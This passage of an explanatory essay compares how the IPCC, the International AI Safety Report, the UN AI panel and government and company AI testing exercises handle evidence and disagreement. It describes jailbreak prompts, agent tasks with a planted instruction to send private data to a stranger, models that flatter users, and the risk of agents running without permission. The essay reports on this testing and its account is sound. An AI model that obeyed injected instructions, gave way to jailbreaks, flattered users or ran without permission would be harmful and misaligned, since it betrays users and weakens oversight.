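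Scientists write the report in between. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and an elected bureau selects them. The bureau must aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of regions and sexes, and a mix of newcomers and veterans. Hicks and Ward count 209 lead authors and 50 review editors from 39 countries for the 2013 volume on the physical science, plus more than 600 contributing authors.

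The first draft goes to outside experts, who normally have eight weeks to comment. A second draft goes to experts and governments for at least eight more weeks. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who cannot also write or review that chapter. They check that the authors deal properly with the comments, and the IPCC (2024) expects them to make sure that "genuine controversies are reflected adequately" in the text. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, every comment and the authors' written answers. ATLAS also circulates drafts to thousands of people but keeps the discussion private.

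Authors have to describe any competing view that has significant scientific support, along with the arguments for it. They also use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, so that "likely" means the same in a chapter on rainfall as in one on ice. The IPCC's guidance has two scales. Likelihood terms give the probability of an outcome:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
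| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence terms run from "very low" to "very high" and describe how well the authors think they understand the matter, based on how much good evidence exists and how consistent it is. If one study gives a probability of 95% but other studies contradict it, the authors should report low confidence and may decide not to give a probability.

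### What governments can change

Governments approve the Summary for Policymakers of an IPCC report line by line, but they accept the main chapters as a whole, without editing them. Authors may then have to adjust a chapter to make it consistent with the approved summary. The IPCC also produces a synthesis of its reports, and governments adopt the longer part of it section by section.

An approval session usually lasts a week. The authors sit on a podium while delegates propose changes to a draft shown on a screen. De Pryck reports that the IPCC would face severe criticism if it changed a statement without the authors' consent. If a few countries object to a sentence, they meet the authors informally in a "huddle". If many object, the chair sets up a contact group, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country.

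When that fails, the summary can record the disagreement in a footnote. Delegates dislike being named there and usually ask for their reservations to go in the minutes instead. Governments can also agree to delete the sentence, so they have more power to remove findings than to rewrite them. In 2014 they removed a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income, because it had implications for the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. The graph stayed in the full report. Some authors complained that the summary had ended up being written by the policymakers it was meant to inform.

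Authors have some bargaining power too. John Broome, a philosopher who worked on the same round of reports, recalls that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides agreed the next day.

In exchange for these concessions, scientists get a text that governments can't easily dispute in climate negotiations. But in 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, then had the minutes state that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report at a UN climate conference.

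Governments control the timetable, so they can also hold up the work. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that governments had again failed to agree on when the next reports should appear. Some wanted the reports in time for a 2028 review of the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to read the drafts.

### The ice missing from the 2007 sea-level range

The IPCC's best-known argument over method was among scientists and concerned sea level rise. Sea level rises because water expands as it warms and because ice on land ends up in the sea. Ice sheets contribute when their surface melts or when their glaciers flow faster into the ocean. By the early 2000s, computer models handled melting and snowfall reasonably well but could not reproduce sudden changes in flow. In 2002 the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Satellites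 also showed glaciers speeding up in Greenland.

The 2007 report left out the effect that the models were missing and told readers so, rather than using the models anyway or estimating the effect separately. Its summary projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s, "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The range assumed that the ice sheets would keep losing ice through flow at the 1993 to 2003 rate. The summary added that if this loss grew in proportion to warming, the upper figures would be 0.1 to 0.2 metres higher, raising 0.59 to as much as 0.79. It said that even larger values were possible and gave no best estimate or upper limit.

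Many readers nevertheless took 0.59 metres for the upper limit. The 2001 report's range had reached 0.88 metres, but the two ranges covered different periods and treated uncertainty differently. The lower figure made scientists seem less worried, although new observations had given ice experts more reason for concern.

A rival method avoided ice models altogether. Stefan Rahmstorf, a German climate scientist, assumed that the sea rises faster the further the temperature is above its pre-industrial level:

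rate of rise = a × (T − T₀)

T is the global temperature, T₀ is the temperature at which sea level would be stable, and a is the rate of sea-level rise for each degree above T₀, which records from the past century put at about 3.4 millimetres a year. If the world averaged 3°C above T₀ for a century, the sea would rise by about 10 millimetres a year, or one metre over the century. Rahmstorf projected a rise of 0.5 to 1.4 metres by 2100. His paper came out only weeks before governments approved the 2007 summary, too late for the IPCC to assess it. It also assumed that a relationship measured during slight warming would hold during much greater warming, which nobody could check.

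The official reason for leaving out rapid ice flow was that the published literature gave no basis for a number. *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012), based on interviews and IPCC documents, found that the way the IPCC had selected authors and divided them into writing groups also made it harder for them to agree on a projection for West Antarctica. Michael Oppenheimer was not a neutral observer, since he was an IPCC author and had publicly criticised the 2007 treatment.

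The choice was honest, since the warning was in the table's heading. But people who plan sea defences need to know how bad the outcome could be, and the headline range left out the process most likely to make it worse.

Later reports included the contribution from ice that had been left out. The figures below are for each report's highest-emissions scenario. Their starting dates differ by up to about 15 years, which changes the figures by only a few centimetres.

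| Report | Projected rise by about 2100 | Treatment of rapid ice flow |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.26–0.59 m | Left out, with a warning |
| 2013 | 0.52–0.98 m ("likely") | Included, except for a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet |
| 2021 | 0.63–1.01 m ("likely") | Included, with a separate figure approaching 2 m (low confidence) |

The 2013 report used better ice models. It discussed methods like Rahmstorf's, which still gave higher results, but gave them low confidence because scientists did not agree that they were reliable. It called its range only "likely", which leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the true figure lies outside it. If that chance splits evenly between the two ends, the sea has about a one-in-six chance of rising above the range's 0.98-metre upper limit, a risk few engineers would accept when designing a sea wall.

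The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report separated agreed findings from disputed ones in 2021. Its likely range for sea level rise covered only processes understood with at least medium confidence, and a separate statement said that a rise of nearly two metres could not be ruled out. This was the best of the three solutions. Planners who can tolerate some flooding can use the likely range, and those protecting a nuclear power station can look at the higher figure. The drawback is that a low-confidence number can easily end up in a headline without its label.

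### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The most embarrassing mistake in the 2007 assessment exaggerated the danger. The Asia chapter in the volume on the effects of climate change called the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 "very high". Many of those glaciers are far too thick to melt that fast. The authors had taken the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which relied on a magazine article. Reviewers, including the Japanese government, had questioned the passage, but the authors left the date in. The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010.

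Line-by-line approval could not have caught the error, because the claim was not in the summary. Reviewers noticed the problem and put their doubts in writing, but nobody made the authors answer them properly.

The IPCC and the UN secretary-general asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. The council's review came out at the end of August 2010. It judged the assessment process successful overall but called for a stronger role for review editors, clearer rules on sources outside scientific journals, a policy on conflicts of interest and a small executive committee to act between plenary sessions. It also criticised authors for expressing high confidence in vague statements with little evidence behind them.

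The IPCC accepted most of this. At a session in Kampala, the IPCC (2011) made decisions about the transparency of reviews, anonymous reviewing and the conduct of approval sessions. It also adopted a protocol for correcting errors, and the record of a 2012 IPCC session mentions a conflict-of-interest policy and new rules for electing the bureau. The Human Brain Project's mediators also had to propose conflict-of-interest rules, but only after a revolt. The IPCC's members asked for an outside review themselves, though newspapers around the world had already reported the error.

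### Does consensus understate risk?

Oppenheimer and others argue that the search for agreement makes assessments too mild. Scientists fear looking alarmist, so they demand more evidence for a frightening result than for a reassuring one. The IPCC tends to leave out disputed numbers, as it did with the contribution from rapid ice flow in 2007. Government approval can weaken the wording further. De Pryck cites research on early IPCC sessions in which Saudi Arabia and the United States tried to focus attention on the remaining uncertainties. A 2014 survey of 90 sea-level specialists supports the view that assessments are too mild. For the highest-emissions scenario, the specialists gave a likely range of 0.7 to 1.2 metres of sea-level rise, compared with the IPCC's 0.52 to 0.98.

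Others answer that IPCC reports have erred in both directions. The Himalayan claim was far too dramatic. In 1990 the IPCC's best estimate was that the world would warm by about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued unchecked. It has since warmed by roughly 0.2°C per decade, partly because some greenhouse gases increased more slowly than the scenario assumed. Consensus also protects readers from being misled by a single striking paper. The specialists who answered the survey did not have to defend their figures to reviewers.

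The evidence fits a narrower version of the complaint. Consensus does not seem to bias estimates of things scientists can measure and model well, such as average warming. It is more likely to understate extreme outcomes they understand poorly, because they disagree about these outcomes and a text that needs everyone's agreement has no obvious place for them. The 2021 sea-level figures show that authors can include such outcomes without pretending to agree.

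### The International AI Safety Report

At a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, governments called for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. The UK government said the IPCC had helped inspire the assessment's guiding principles. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025. The second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026 and focuses on risks from the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as their use in cyberattacks or a loss of human control over them.

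More than 100 experts contributed to the report. A team of over 30 people wrote the text, and outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went for review to senior academic advisers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel of government nominees. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. None of these groups could veto a sentence, because the chair and the writers had "full discretion" over the content.

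Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries that nominated panel members:

- **Europe:** France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the UK
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- **The Middle East:** Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa:** Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda
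- **The Americas:** Brazil, Canada, Chile and Mexico

The European Union, the OECD and the United Nations also nominated members. The United States, where most leading AI companies are based, is not on the list. Nominating someone commits a government to very little. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, or even of its chair.

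The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for handling disagreement in the first edition of the International AI Safety Report. A notice that the government updated in July 2025 still presented them as the rules for the second edition. The chair and the secretariat first try to bring the advisory panel to a consensus. If they fail, the chair decides. Panel members then see a nearly final version, and any who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

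This lets dissenters record an objection in a footnote, as IPCC delegates can, without letting them delete text. But the document offers the option only to panel members and doesn't mention the writers, who know the evidence best and may have lost an argument with the chair. A writer who objects could presumably resign or publish separately, as Giromini and six colleagues did at CDF, but has no stated right to a footnote.

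The rules also require the report to state where and why experts in the wider field disagree. The 2026 edition (Bengio et al.) does this well on jobs. It reports that some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost to automation, while others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. It adds that early evidence shows no effect on total employment but some decline in demand for younger workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

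A less helpful passage in the introduction acknowledges that "contributors differ on some points" and says they share a belief in open scientific discussion, but it doesn't name the points. Policymakers would probably like to know whether the contributors disagreed about a detail of cybersecurity or about the likelihood of losing control of AI.

Writing without government approval is much faster. The second edition appeared about a year after the first and covered evidence published before December 2025. Speed matters more in this field than in climate science, because an assessment that took the IPCC's six or seven years would describe systems that nobody used any more. Bengio and colleagues report that, by the time of the second edition, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

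The arrangement depends heavily on one person and one government. Bengio has final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. The secretariat is at the UK AI Security Institute, which also tests AI models jointly with other governments. According to the UK government (2025), the secretariat will stay there until the participating countries agree on a long-term international host.

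### The United Nations' panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created a second body in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It is to produce a yearly assessment of the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, but may not recommend policies. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two of any nationality. The secretary-general chose them from over 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* reports that the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel still includes two Americans, as well as two Chinese scientists. It elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

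Countries disagreed from the start over how much governments should influence the panel. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the negotiations, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that they wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. As a compromise, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have let an advisory council add dissenting footnotes, and amend the text if two thirds of its members agreed. The General Assembly instead adopted a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own rules of procedure. UN officials have no right to review or approve the panel's findings.

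The panel first met on 3 March 2026. Four months later, in time for a conference of governments in Geneva, it published its first output, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel prepared the report through seven working groups, a three-day meeting in Madrid and more than 60 online meetings. The report lists questions on which the panel could not yet draw confident conclusions, such as whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies. The first full annual report is due in 2027.

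Ressa, the panel's co-chair, described the drafting to the General Assembly in June, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). She said any member could challenge the wording, add evidence or register that they could not support a passage, and that such dissent "stays visible". She also warned that 40 people who must agree "build toward the center", and told governments to treat the panel's first report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Oppenheimer made the same complaint about the IPCC.

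The panel's members may have been able to see the dissent, but the published report contains only a general disclaimer. It describes a "broad consensus" and says that no member has to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. They want it to publish how it reaches conclusions, including how it treats minority views, and to use calibrated terms for confidence. They also ask for public declarations of members' interests. The panel requires members to disclose conflicts, but Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the report. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies.

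The panel had four months to write its first report, which was a reasonable excuse for not settling all this. The excuse will be weaker in 2027, because the IPCC's published procedures already contain most of what the panel's critics ask for, and the panel would only need to adapt them.

The two AI assessments are also less independent than they look. Bengio leads the safety report and co-leads the UN panel. Two UN panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report, and Ressa told the General Assembly that her panel had relied on that report's synthesis of AI's risks. If both bodies reach the same conclusion, governments should not count it as two independent confirmations.

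### Approval or discretion

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the writers | An elected bureau | The chair | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list |
| Who settles the wording | Governments and authors for the summary, authors for the chapters | The chair | The 40 members |
| How dissenters go on record | Footnote or minutes | Footnote or appendix, for advisory panel members | No published rule as of July 2026 |
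| Time between reports | Six to seven years per cycle | About a year | A year, after a first report in four months |

The case for government approval is that officials who have argued over every line of a report know what it contains and find it harder to dismiss later. Oweke thinks findings produced in complete isolation from governments risk being irrelevant to them. But approval is slow, and a government can use it to remove whatever embarrasses it. With AI, the countries most likely to object would be those whose companies build the most capable models. The United States voted against even appointing the UN panel, so a veto over sentences seems unlikely to have secured both its support and a useful text.

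Author discretion is the better choice for a fast-moving subject, provided that the authors also have duties. The IPCC requires its authors to answer every review comment in writing and publishes the answers. The AI safety report's published principles contain no such requirement. Adding one would let outsiders see which objections the authors had rejected and why, without reducing the chair's power.

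## Joint testing of AI models by governments and rival companies

Assessments such as the International AI Safety Report rely on tests of AI models, but two teams can get different scores for the same model. Since November 2024, an international network of government AI institutes has been trying to work out why this happens and how to prevent it. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

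In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology attributed the new name to the group's "evolving priorities" in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The name no longer mentions safety, but it fits the members' earlier work, since their three joint exercises mainly compared testing methods and did not try to decide whether any model was dangerous.

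### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. The teams chose easy benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) because they wanted to compare their procedures (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (% correct) | 96.2 (89.9 before debugging) | 94.8 | 96.4 |
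| Reading comprehension (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower than the US score. The teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and found that their programs extracted the final answer in different ways and allowed different lengths of reasoning. A model can solve a problem and still get no credit if it reaches the length limit before stating the answer, or states it in a form the program doesn't recognise. After the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's score nearly matched the US score.

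The reading scores differed by up to 9.4 points, although nobody had made a mistake. An F1 score penalises a model both for leaving out words of the correct answer and for adding others. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. Such effort to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation. The American score is a better guide to what the model can do, and the British one is probably closer to what a casual user would get. The teams dealt with the difference by reporting the range of scores and the method behind each.

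### Ten languages and two kinds of grader

For the second exercise, in February 2025, members translated more than 6,000 prompts to find out whether models' safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine participants tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts asked for private information or help with crimes, or used tricks to get around the safeguards (jailbreaking). Singapore ran all the tests. A third AI model judged every reply, then people who knew the language did the same, and their verdict counted.

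Human evaluators found 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Acceptability rates were slightly lower in most languages than in English, though all were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English rate. Jailbreaking prompts drew unacceptable replies most often. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of them.

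The AI judge and the humans disagreed on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages. They disagreed on 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese, more than the entire gap between English and the other languages. A team that relied on the judge alone could have missed that gap or exaggerated it. The disagreements arose most often when the judge accepted a reply that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In reply to a prompt about how to run a DNA test on a lock of another person's hair, the model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained the sample requirements, and only the human grader objected.

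The human graders also disagreed with each other. They revised their definitions as they graded and added a "not applicable" label for replies that made no sense. Canada graded the Cantonese replies by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some prompts pointless. One asked for help infringing the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

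Members also tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks. This time they agreed on the prompts beforehand and all used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time they might otherwise have spent reconciling results, as they had in November.

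### Testing agents

In July 2025 members turned to testing agents, AI systems that use tools such as web browsers to carry out multi-step tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants. The United States is not among them, although the testers used software that its institute had written.

In the part that Singapore led, two agents used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as retrieving another person's chat history. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send private data to a stranger. The larger agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed between 14% and 35%.

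With 156 tasks and a pass rate near half, the standard error is about 4 points, so a difference of a few points between two languages could be due to chance. An agent could also fail without being dangerous, for example by refusing a harmless task. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, so the low pass rates reflect poor task performance as well as weak safeguards.

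Judging agents was harder than judging chat replies. One AI judge disagreed with humans on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23–41%. Some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Humans failed them for having started, while some AI judges passed them because they hadn't finished. Applying a lesson from the February exercise, the participants kept the AI judges' verdicts off the main sheet that the human graders used. They concluded that testers should agree on how to grade ambiguous tasks before testing starts.

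In the part that the UK led, three participants gave two other models hacking puzzles. The participants were the UK, Australia and the European Commission's AI Office (*AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They started from the same settings and then changed one at a time.

| Setting | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Temperature (how random the model's output is) | Higher values hurt Model E, with little effect on Model F |
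| Token limit (how much text the model may process) | Doubling it from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped |
| Wording of the instructions | No significant effect |
| Removing one tool | No significant effect |
| Number of attempts at each task | Uncertainty fell up to five attempts, then levelled off |

The choice of benchmark mattered more than any of these settings. Small differences in method had large effects in the 2024 pilot, but its three teams had worked separately, while the 2025 testers shared a baseline and varied it in a controlled way. The 2025 testers also used only two models, neither good at the harder puzzles, and extra tokens don't help a model that can't find a next step. The Network's later guidance cites British work in which bigger token budgets did raise success rates on hacking tasks.

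Even so, an error got into the published results. Seah and colleagues found that Model E's performance fell at higher temperatures, but the official summary, the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, attributes the fall to Model F. The summary also reports that the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the success rates may be too low.

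### What the members have agreed on

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement from the San Diego meeting. Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before running it, match their elicitation to that purpose, and describe each evaluation separately. Others should be able to repeat the work. Evaluators should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, and report how uncertain they are. They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists and consider different languages and cultures.

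Few people would object to any of this, but the members and companies at the meeting left five harder questions open. They had made uneven progress on those questions by July 2026, when the Network met in Seoul and published its first best-practice document.

| Question left open in San Diego | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should evaluators start from a theory of how a model could cause harm? | They may use one as evidence that a benchmark is relevant |
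| What should they test first when money is short? | France's institute advises starting with the decision the results will inform. The joint document still calls the question open |
| What should they keep secret? | Canada's institute recommends openness, except about things like weapons data and ways to jailbreak models |
| How flexible should report templates be? | The joint document sets no template |
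| How should they test whole AI systems, as opposed to models? | Singapore's institute has published advice. The joint document leaves out agents |

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the French, Canadian and Singaporean papers, each of which is the work of a single institute. The joint document is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which settles the main argument from the pilot. Evaluators who compare models should always score the answers in the same way. They may prompt each model differently to find out what it can do, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its ability. They should check AI judges against human graders on a representative sample, keep complete logs, and record every setting.

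The document also addresses a common form of cheating, often unintentional, in which evaluators adjust their prompts until the score on the final test looks good. It recommends tuning prompts on one set of questions and reporting results on another, with 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation as a starting point. The Cogitate researchers did nearly the reverse with their brain scans, choosing their methods on a third of the participants and holding back the rest. For a benchmark with 40 questions, such as the harder set of hacking puzzles, the Network's split would leave only 8 to 12 for the final score. With ten questions and a success rate of about half, the standard error is 16 percentage points. The document warns, however, that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more.

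The guidance covers less than the members had already tested. It applies to automatically graded tests of what a model can do. It excludes the interpretation of results, as well as tests of safeguards and of agents, which were the main subjects of the second and third exercises. The three institutes had discussed preregistering their tests in 2024, but the guidance calls preregistration best practice only in its glossary.

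### Recommendations that nobody has to follow

The Network can't require anyone to use its methods or take part in its exercises. The United States helped lead the first exercise, contributed some analysis to the second, and was absent from the third. Its absence matters more than most countries' would, because most of the leading AI companies are based there.

Companies don't have to supply models either. The members have mostly tested models that anyone can download, which are usually less capable than the best closed ones. They anonymised the results of the second and third exercises, so a buyer can't tell which model did worse. The summary of the February 2025 exercise says nobody should use the results to judge whether a system is unsafe or fit for release.

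When Singapore's maths score rose by six points, no company lost a sale and no government had to change a decision, which probably made cooperation easier. Technical staff could meet every week, share their code and fix the problem. But the Network has not yet had to settle a dispute in which one side badly wanted a particular answer.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Rival companies have more to lose from an unfavourable result, but in the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The models were already on sale, and the testers used them through developer APIs. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its own models that would have blocked the tests.

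Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in simulated situations, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Almost all the models from both companies sometimes flattered users or went along with their mistaken beliefs. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at prioritizing a developer's instructions over a user's, but easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models declined to answer factual questions up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often but made more things up.

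Both companies warned that the comparison was not like for like, because each knew its own models much better than the other's and did not have the same access to both. OpenAI noted that models could not look anything up during its factual tests, although people often use them with a search tool. It also found that its automatic grader had misjudged some of the jailbreak attempts, the same weakness that the government institutes had found in their AI judges.

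These are fair cautions, and the design made them hard to resolve. The companies ran different tests, so neither confirmed nor contradicted the other's results. ATLAS and CMS can check each other's results when they look for the same particle. If both companies had run one agreed set of tests on all six models, they could have separated differences between the models from differences between the testers.

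Commercial rivalry also limited trust between Anthropic and OpenAI. Soon after the testing, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken the terms of use. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the cutoff was unrelated to the testing.

A later pilot used an outside tester instead. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates the most capable AI models, ran it with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally, including the risk that agents might start running without permission. METR stated that no company had removed information that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. An outside tester does not compete with the companies, but it still depends on them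 for access.

### METR and Anthropic's August report

METR and Anthropic had a more serious disagreement over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more, capabilities could grow faster than anyone can test them. Anthropic publishes regular reports on this and other risks. METR (2026) reviewed the February report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too vaguely worded. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could do all the research itself.

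Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, included an updated threshold for this risk. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models improve, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

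METR had access to a private version with different wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

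The disagreement was fairly narrow. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate, but METR was right to object, because no available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2 and readers needed to know that Anthropic considered a figure above 2 plausible.

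### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR based its review on a much larger investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about 15 interviews and accepted no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it received, which includes measurements from different stages of training, the computing power each stage used, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

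METR's main public evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

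Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Brinsa describes this as the view of most of the staff who worked on the assessment, which implies that some did not share it. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level (1 + 0.8), so people who accept METR's figures could still disagree about whether AI had doubled the pace.

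Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and state whether they depended on the missing evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

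These terms were better than those for a smaller review METR had published two weeks earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed its publication. It did not use the veto or remove anything. In November the company could no longer remove evidence secretly, but METR had seen far more that the company might want to remove.

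Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible. A competitor could learn from the redacted text which research methods work, and anyone worried about AI progress speeding up has reason to keep that information private. But the redactions also protected Anthropic's commercial position while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't separate the two motives. Mowshowitz, who thinks the published evidence understates METR's case, wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

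In a filing for investors early that November, Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not taken part in the investigation or seen the unredacted report, thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The company therefore accepted that the threshold applied without conceding that its August report was wrong.

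## Proposals for a joint AI safety institution

Anthropic wrote the threshold it argued about with METR in 2026 and decided how much of METR's evidence outsiders could read. A joint institution could take both decisions away from the company concerned. In one family of proposals, AI companies would set common rules and check that everyone follows them. In the other, governments would pay for a shared laboratory, usually called a "CERN for AI".

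### Borrowing from the brokers

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members share safety information and publish guidance, but the Forum doesn't license models or punish companies that ignore its advice.

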